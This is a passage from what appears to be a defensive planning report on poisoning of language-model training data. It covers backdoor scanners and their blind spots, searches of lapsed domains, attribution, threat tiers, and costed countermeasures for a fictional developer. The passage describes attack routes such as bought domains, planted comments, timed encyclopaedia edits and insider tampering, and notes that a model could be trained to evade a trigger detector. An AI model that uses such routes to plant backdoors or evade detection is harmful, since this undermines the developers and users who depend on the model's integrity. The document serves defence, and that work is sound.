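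The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a small test of the assumption that poisoned models reveal their backdoors. The test used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Microsoft's full scanner might have done better because it uses special markers to draw out memorised text.

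*ToxScreen* tested about 24,000 random tokens on each poisoned model and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This overstates what a defender could achieve, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list, put each candidate in the right position and knew which behaviour to look for. In one case, the trigger's first place was meaningless because 97% of the random tokens also produced the behaviour.

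Another clue came from a standard test of truthfulness, on which some poisoned models scored up to ten percentage points higher or lower than clean ones. A developer needs a clean version of the same model to notice such a difference.

The most promising result for small models comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. An attacker who knew the method could train a model to keep the trigger out of first place in Khilar's ranking, although it still came first in some parts of the model.

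Detectors of this kind are little use against belief manipulation. *BackFlush* (2026) observes that most existing methods assume a narrow, explicit trigger and do not extend to misinformation. Larkmoor could instead ask each new version of its model the same questions about disputed subjects and look for sudden changes in the answers. The team could use a change to decide which documents to check first, but it would not prove poisoning, since shifts in the news or the mix of sources could also cause it.

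### Following the history of a source

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already poisoned an image dataset by buying lapsed domains. After such an attack, a domain should have both a new owner and images that have changed since the dataset's release. To check for a change of owner, they looked up the last purchase date in public registration records.

Comparing image hashes reveals every change, even a harmless one. A measure of visual similarity ignores most harmless changes, but an attacker could design an image to evade it.

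The search started with CC3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, because the original images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, the similarity measure found only one where the images had changed and the domain had a new owner. A domain squatter, someone who buys domain names to resell them or show advertisements, owned it and had replaced every image with an advertisement. Comparing hashes turned up two more domains that seemed to have been bought again, but both still had their original owners. Their domain records had lapsed for a time, and the images had only been re-encoded.

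For LAION-400M, researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images from November 2021, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. Changes were so common that a change alone was almost useless as a warning sign.

The researchers could not investigate 4.2 million domains, so they checked a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. Some still had their original owners, some were for sale, and others had redacted records, but none appeared malicious.

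The search covered two of the study's ten datasets and left out small domains in CC3M. In LAION-400M, it covered roughly one changed domain in a thousand. It would also have missed an attacker who hacked a website without buying the domain, or who restored the original images before the researchers downloaded them. An attacker targeting one subject might well choose small domains with suitable captions, which the search was least likely to include.

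Larkmoor could do the same with text by looking for pages that differ from their copies in another crawl and belong to domains with new owners. Either sign alone would flag too many pages, but requiring both could narrow the search to roughly the level in the last row of the false-alarm table.

### The value of an empty search

How reassuring it is to find no evidence of an attack depends on the chance that the search would have found one. Let *b* be the team's estimate, before the search, that an attack has happened, and *f* the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the estimate becomes

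*b* × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *b* × *f*)

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its training data has been poisoned. If it searches the data and finds nothing, and the search had a 90% chance of detecting an attack if there was one, the estimate falls to 1.1%. If the search had only a 5% chance of detecting it, the estimate falls only to 9.5%, so the team has learned almost nothing.

For CC3M, *f* was fairly high for an attacker who bought a sizeable domain and visibly replaced its images before the check. For LAION-400M, it was about 0.1% for an attacker with one small domain. Finding no evidence of manipulation therefore provides some reassurance about large, crude attacks on these datasets, but almost none about small ones.

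The same calculation applies to a model scan. If Larkmoor thought there was a 2% chance that its model contained a backdoor with a fixed response, a clean result from Microsoft's scanner would reduce that to about 0.24%, assuming the scanner's reported detection rate. The team couldn't do this calculation for a backdoor that depends on context, because nobody has measured how often the scanner would find one.

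A lack of public reports is weaker evidence than either search. Many developers may never have looked for poisoning, and those who found it might keep quiet. When Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public datasets after the July 2026 breach, the value of that statement depended on whether its records would have shown an altered file. Larkmoor's reports should therefore state which sources the team searched, what kind of attack it searched for, and how many test documents the detector missed.

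### Attribution

If the team finds planted text and wants to know who was responsible, it has to identify the account that published the text, the person who used the account, the organisation that person worked for, and any sponsor behind the organisation. The evidence can be strong for one of these and weak for the next. In the XZ Utils case, investigators know the account but not the person, and for the Pravda network they know the administrator but not the sponsor, if there is one.

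Technical evidence includes domain registrations, payments, network addresses and files that also appear in other operations. Behavioural evidence includes the attacker's working hours, language mistakes and habits, such as preparing accounts months in advance. Strategic evidence concerns who would benefit and why the attack happened when it did. It is usually the weakest of the three, because several governments, companies and private supporters may want the same result.

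The team can judge each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the suspect were guilty:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the suspect did it ÷ chance if somebody else did)

Suppose somebody has planted articles that support a government's claim to an island, and the team starts by putting the chance that the government is responsible at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the government were responsible, there would be a 90% chance that the articles supported its claim. If somebody else were, the chance might still be 30%, because the government has sympathisers. Since 90% is three times 30%, the odds triple to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the government is responsible.

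The team then learns that a company that often works for the government paid for the domains. The team puts the chance of this at 40% if the government was responsible and 2% if it was not. The odds that the government was responsible rise twentyfold to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%. These inputs are guesses, and multiplying them this way assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent.

Somebody else may have arranged the payment to incriminate the government, a tactic called a false flag. If the team thinks this is plausible, it might raise the second chance from 2% to 10%, which would lower the final figure from 94% to 75%. Evidence that is easy to fake, such as language or working hours, should change the estimate very little. Payments from a real company's account are harder to fake, and a long record of them is harder still.

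Intelligence agencies often describe their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. These levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the judgement is true. Larkmoor's team could use "low" when its evidence is mainly motive and style, "moderate" when technical evidence supports them but another explanation remains plausible, and "high" when several independent records agree and a false flag would have required access to all of them. In the island example, the team should report moderate confidence at most, even with a probability of 94%, because a single payment accounts for most of that figure.

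Planted text usually leaves less evidence than an intrusion. An intruder needs tools, stolen passwords and computers to control the attack, any of which may turn up in another case. The intrusion at Hugging Face left a long log, and OpenAI had its own records. Someone who publishes a false article may leave only a web page and an account, and publishing is ordinary and lawful. Other people may also have copied the article, so the oldest copy in the corpus may not be the original. If a language model wrote it, the style may reveal little about who asked for it.

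Some poisoned documents contain better clues to who made them. The documents that planted Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor had to include the address of the attacker's server. An investigator could look up who registered the address and search for it in other attacks. Text that only shifts a model's beliefs does not need to contain such a clue.

Hershkovitz describes state operations as "plausibly deniable" and often partly run by contractors, and calls forensic attribution methods immature and costly. Using a contractor can hide the sponsor, because the domains and payments lead to a company that has other customers. Investigators usually need a contract, a message or a witness to connect an attack to its sponsor, and a developer has no legal power to obtain these. Larkmoor might therefore name the account with high confidence, the company with moderate confidence and the government with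 low confidence in the same case.

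## Building the security plan around the actors

Larkmoor may never learn who planted a text, but it has to decide which attackers to plan for before it can set a budget. Checking hashes costs little and stops an attacker who has bought a lapsed domain. Protecting against a government that secretly orders a publisher to alter its archive would require independent copies in another country, and might still fail. Known dangers that a company decides not to pay to prevent are part of its residual risk.

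### Which attackers to withstand

RAND matches its five tiers of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which would probably stop the attackers in its tier. SL2 is meant to stop individual professional hackers, and SL3 adds criminal groups and insiders. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, so costs add up. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most to Larkmoor because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

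A single security level is too coarse for a training corpus. The team expects states to act mostly through open publishing and patient editing, which need no secret capabilities. If it wrote off all state attacks as "beyond our means", it would ignore the most likely attack because it couldn't afford to defend against the most expensive one. It therefore decides which combinations of actor and route to defend against.

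| Decision | Actor and route |
|---|---|
| Resist | Anyone, including a state, who uses comments, web pages or encyclopaedia edits; one dishonest contractor; an intruder with one stolen password |
| Detect and recover | Several contractors working together; a criminal group or stray AI agent with wide access to a supplier |
| Accept | A government that secretly controls a supplier; slanted text that nobody can tell from honest opinion |

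"Resist" means keeping planted text below the amount likely to change the model, since no developer can keep all of it out. A named manager should sign the last row, so that the company accepts those risks knowingly.

### What the published frameworks cover

The frameworks that rank attackers mostly deal with theft, while the guidance on poisoning rarely ranks attackers. Larkmoor has to combine the two.

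RAND says it focused on weights partly because they are easier to secure. A developer controls its own weights, but training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers. Some of RAND's measures still suit data. At SL2, a company reviews its suppliers' security. At SL3, it expects suppliers to be about as secure as it is, and it requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions. RAND's main advice at SL3 is to leave attackers as few ways in as possible, which is much harder to do with a corpus that is 97% web pages.

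Later work on the same levels has not filled the gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is a design for protecting finished models from the most advanced states. It covers the integrity of weights, algorithms and the data a model handles in use, but its summary does not mention training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework for design secrets "conditional rather than prescriptive", because it describes the security needed for a given secret against a given attacker. Larkmoor can likewise describe the security each of its sources needs against a given attacker.

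RAND notes that AI companies' safety policies also often define security levels by the type of attacker they are meant to stop. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google focus their security mainly on preventing the theft of model weights. Anthropic has since replaced its version, and these policies change often, so Larkmoor should check the current text before copying anything.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Larkmoor has just made that choice. The chapter's security commitment mainly covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, and it applies only to the most capable models.

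Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data. After this year's amendments, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general language model is not automatically high-risk, but a customer who builds a recruitment tool on Larkmoor's model will probably ask how Larkmoor protects its data.

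NIST, the American standards institute, also covers poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which sorts them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The taxonomy helps the team describe an attack, but not decide whether a criminal or a government is likely to carry it out.

The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which America's National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers lapsed domains, timed encyclopaedia edits, web crawls and insiders who alter data after it arrives. Its main readers are organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, and some of its advice does not suit Larkmoor. The NSA advises anyone who lacks the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it. Following that advice would leave Larkmoor with 3% of its corpus.

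Two other NSA recommendations are outdated or were doubtful from the start. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That may dilute a false belief, but results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest it does little against a backdoor. The NSA also treats abrupt changes in a model as a likelier sign of attack than gradual ones. But someone who patiently edits an encyclopaedia would change the model gradually, so the team should not dismiss gradual changes as ordinary drift.

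Alt and colleagues give two groups of measures in their guide for the German security agency. M1 covers data management and includes controlled access, saved versions, and a record of which source went into which model. M2 covers integrity and includes varied collection times, signed data, and many sources of different origins. The guide strongly advises signed data ("should") and treats varied collection times as optional ("can").

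### Do actor ratings matter?

The argument against rating actors is that anyone, including a hobbyist, can use the easiest routes, so a developer gains little by working out whether a spy could use them too. The NSA calls the attack through lapsed domains, which Carlini and colleagues priced at $60, a viable threat from people with few resources. Anthropic described creating 250 malicious documents as "trivial compared to creating millions" in a blog post quoted by ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

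This argument is right about the order of work. Larkmoor would treat comments separately whether it feared teenagers or a foreign ministry. But the argument exaggerates how easy the public routes are. ExecutiveGov writes that attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. The experiment put the documents straight into the training data and tested no model above 13 billion parameters. The team estimated that an attacker would have to post at least 6,300 comments.

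Supporters of actor ratings point out that the cheap defences don't stop some attackers. Carlini and colleagues assume that a dataset's maintainer is honest and that no insider or intruder has altered its index. A published hash doesn't protect against an intruder who can replace both the index and the hash. Independent copies of the hashes would guard against this, but a developer who worries only about hobbyists has no reason to pay for them.

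Money gives a clearer test. Suppose the annotation supplier delivers 20,000 sample answers a year. A second reader who spent five minutes on each would need about 1,700 hours, or roughly $100,000 at $60 an hour. If a malicious contractor would cause a loss of $10 million, the expected yearly loss is

0.5% × $10 million = $50,000

for an attack with a yearly probability of 0.5%, and $200,000 for one with a probability of 2%. The second reader is a waste of money in one case and may be a good purchase in the other. The actor rating therefore decides the matter, although nobody can say which probability is right.

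Ratings are therefore useful for closed sources but almost irrelevant for public ones. Because the ratings are so uncertain, Larkmoor should start with measures cheap enough to be worthwhile at either probability.

### Text that anyone can plant

Comments are the easiest place to begin. Graf and colleagues suggest removing them before training or filtering them more strictly than the rest of the page. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so one set of rules could find most of them. If 3.4% of Larkmoor's pages have comments, as in the researchers' sample, removing them would cut text from about 33 million pages, including some useful questions and corrections. Neither removing nor filtering comments would stop an attacker who owns the whole page.

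Graf and colleagues also propose comparing each page with its copy from an earlier crawl and giving new comments extra scrutiny. This helps against a sudden campaign, but a comment posted two crawls ago would no longer count as new and would escape that scrutiny. Website owners can do more by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post, though Larkmoor cannot make them.

For encyclopaedias, time is the best filter. Carlini and colleagues calculate what would happen if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit. If the copying lasted 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a bad edit would be about

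1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90%

This assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from other accounts. Only Wikimedia can change the order, but Larkmoor can take a snapshot, wait a month before using the text, and then use the public page histories to remove passages that volunteers have since reverted.

Waiting a month gives editors time to revert many bad edits. About 50% of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues studied came within five minutes, and 90% within a day. A plausible lie in a neglected article would still survive any delay. Larkmoor should also accept changes made during the wait only from trusted editors, so that an attacker can't use that time to delete true statements. The corpus would be a month older, but that hardly matters for a model that takes months to build.

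Varying collection times works on the same principle. If Larkmoor's own downloader visits addresses at unpredictable times and in random order, an intruder has to keep a hacked page altered for longer, which gives the page's owner more time to notice. This requires only a small software change, but it doesn't help with pages from Common Crawl, which sets its own schedule, or pages on the attacker's own site.

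If the maintainer hashed the listed content before an attack, the team can detect and reject new content served from a lapsed domain. This check can't detect content that was already false when it was hashed, and it also rejects honest changes. Web pages change even more often than pictures because their advertisements and dates are updated, so a list of text pages should include hashes of the extracted article rather than the whole page. If a list has no hashes, the team can use archived copies of the pages from when the maintainer compiled the list.

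The NSA and Carlini and colleagues also suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. For text, this could backfire because the Pravda network publishes the same stories on dozens of sites, so they would pass a simple count. Larkmoor would have to count independent owners instead of sites, which takes research and still fails if the owners are hidden. Requiring agreement would also exclude true facts that only one local newspaper has reported.

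### Changes by insiders and intruders

Digital signatures let a publisher mark a file with a secret key, so that Larkmoor can check who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. They protect against someone replacing a file on a host or during a download, but not against a dishonest publisher or a thief who has the key, as the XZ Utils case showed. Checking a signature takes little effort, but many suppliers do not sign their files, so Larkmoor may have to require signatures in the contract.

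Once data has arrived, the greatest danger is somebody who can edit it without being noticed. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that the provenance record be append-only, so people can add entries but not change or remove them. Before each training run, software checks the record's certificate. If the check fails, the company stops the run and audits the data.

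A provenance record of 300 bytes per document would take up 300 gigabytes for Larkmoor's whole corpus, which is cheap to store. The larger expenses are the engineering and the occasional false alarm that leaves costly computers idle. The record lets Larkmoor find and remove everything from a bad source, but it does not keep poison out, because it can accurately describe where a false article came from. Somebody without access to the data must hold a copy of the record to guard against forged entries.

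Carlini and colleagues propose going further with public logs of what each maintainer distributes, so that any customer could check that it received the same dataset as everyone else. The logs would expose an intruder who sent Larkmoor a special version, but they work only if suppliers take part, and they cannot reveal poison sent to all customers.

Two-person control means that one employee proposes a change to the data and another approves it. It stops a lone insider or a thief with one employee's password. It doesn't stop two people working together, catch changes made before the data is delivered, or help if the second person approves without reading. Approving a new version of the hub dataset might take an hour a month, which is easy to afford. Having a second person read every sample answer costs $100,000.

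Limiting each contractor's contribution is a cheaper substitute. If Larkmoor accepted no more than 40 answers from any one contractor, a single dishonest writer would fall just short of the 50 to 90 poisoned examples needed in the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the supplier would need at least 500 contractors to write 20,000 answers, and training so many people would be expensive and might lower quality. The supplier must also check identities carefully, because one person with two false names could evade the limit. Alt and colleagues recommend having several independent people rate a model's answers, which limits each person's influence.

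Contracts and audits address what happens before delivery. Larkmoor should have the right to see a supplier's access logs and to hear about a break-in within days. Mercor notified its contractors in June, about two months after the intrusion ended. The NSA also advises customers to ask for a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier that has never looked for any can sign it honestly. Audits cost money and test only the period they cover. Neither audits nor contracts will help if a government forbids the supplier to speak.

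The team can check a publisher's delivery for itself by comparing articles with the public website. If an intruder had altered 10,000 of the 9 million licensed articles, each random comparison would have about one chance in 900 of finding one. The chance of finding at least one in *n* comparisons is

1 − (1 − 10,000 ÷ 9,000,000)^*n*

which reaches 95% at about 2,700 comparisons. Software can make the comparisons, and a person needs to read only the articles that differ. For 250 altered articles, the team would need about 108,000 comparisons. The method fails if the intruder changed the website too, or if the publisher itself planted the text.

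### Copies and retraining

Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to plan what they will do when they lose confidence in their data. For Larkmoor, that means being able to go back to an earlier state.

A trillion tokens of English text takes up roughly four terabytes, so keeping the exact corpus used for each model costs little. The raw web pages take up much more space. Instead of keeping them all, the team can record each page's location in Common Crawl's archive, though the archive may later remove it. Larkmoor's contracts for licensed text must also allow it to keep copies. Retained copies don't prevent an attack, and they don't help if an intruder can alter all of them, so at least one should be kept offline or with another company.

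Retraining removes the effects of planted text only if the team has found all of it. The computing cost follows from a common rule of thumb, six operations for each parameter and token. If Larkmoor's model has 7 billion parameters, one pass through the corpus takes

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² operations

A modern AI chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 29,000 hours to retrain the model. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $73,000, not counting staff and lost time. A model with ten times the parameters and 20 times the text would cost 200 times as much, or nearly $15 million. A small developer can therefore realistically consider full retraining, while a large one will want to avoid it.

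Recovering from bad fine-tuning data takes less work. If Larkmoor saves the model just before fine-tuning, it can drop a bad batch of sample answers and repeat only the training from that point on.

### Larkmoor's plan

All the costs in this plan are assumptions. The large budget includes every measure in the small one, except those it replaces with stronger ones.

| | Small budget: $150,000 a year | Large budget: $2 million a year |
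|---|---|---|
| Staff | Most of one engineer's time | Seven people |
| Web crawl | Remove comments; block known propaganda networks; check trusted domains for new owners | Compare pages with earlier crawls; group sites by owner |
| Address list | Use only entries with matching hashes; vary collection times | Replace live downloads with archived copies |
| Encyclopaedia | Wait a month and remove reverted passages | Have native speakers review disputed subjects in small editions |
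| Public code | Avoid releases less than a month old | Scan for unsafe patterns and discard flagged files |
| Hub dataset | Keep to one saved version; two people approve any change | Read every example before use |
| Licensed articles | Require prompt notice of break-ins; compare 2,700 articles with the website | Compare the whole archive; audit publishers; use suppliers in several countries |
| Sample answers | Accept at most 40 from each contractor | Have a second person read them all; audit the supplier |
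| Records | Provenance record, with a copy held outside the company | Signed, append-only record, checked before every run |
| Recovery | Keep each corpus and the model from before fine-tuning; write a retraining plan | Reserve computing time; rehearse every year with harmless test documents |
| Accepted risk | Coordinated insiders; states with power over a supplier | States with power over several suppliers or holders of copies |

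With the same 2% yearly probability and $10 million loss as before, the small plan pays for itself only if it removes at least three-quarters of the risk. Even if the large plan removed all the risk, it would break even at that probability only if the loss were at least $100 million. The large plan could make sense if thousands of companies let agents built on the model run commands on their computers.

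If the engineer has time for only a few of these measures in the first month, the provenance record should be among them. Text that enters the corpus without a record may be impossible to trace later, but the team can add most of the other measures before the next training run.

### Planning errors and their signs

Each of these mistakes leaves a sign that a manager can look for without technical knowledge.

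| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Reusing a plan against theft | It describes locks and encryption but not who can edit each source |
| Giving each actor a single rating | "States" are out of scope, and so is their open propaganda |
| Treating a certificate as an inspection | Nobody can say what the supplier checked |
| Counting copies as independent sources | A claim has 50 sources with nearly the same wording |
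| Trusting size | The risk estimate for backdoors falls whenever the corpus grows |
| Letting people control their own records | The same administrator can edit both the data and its log |
| Never testing recovery | Nobody knows how long it would take to remove one supplier's text |

A manager can easily test for the last error by picking a supplier at random and asking the team to list that supplier's documents and every model trained on them. If the team takes a week to answer, it would lose that week in a real incident too.

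### Events that should trigger a review

The team reviews the plan before every training run, but some events require action sooner. The most urgent is a break-in at a supplier. Larkmoor should stop using that supplier's new deliveries the same day and compare earlier ones with saved copies. If a supplier changes owner, Larkmoor should make the same comparison and reassess the country whose laws now apply.

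New uses of the model can matter as much as new attackers. If Larkmoor lets its model run commands or move money, an attack could cause larger losses, so measures that were too expensive may become worthwhile. Larkmoor should also review the plan when it adds a language with little text online, because a small group could supply a large share of that text.

Ratings of actors also go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable, so the team should re-rate hobbyists and hacktivists whenever a widely available model becomes much better at hacking. Larkmoor will also have to lower its planning figure if researchers show that a few hundred documents are enough for the file-path backdoor in an agent.

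Changes in how a source publishes its data are easy to miss. The NSA's 2025 guidance describes two Wikipedia snapshots a month, but there has been only one a month since January 2026. A team still following the old schedule could wait for the wrong file or misjudge how long an edit had been public. Somebody should check every source's schedule, format and terms at least twice a year.
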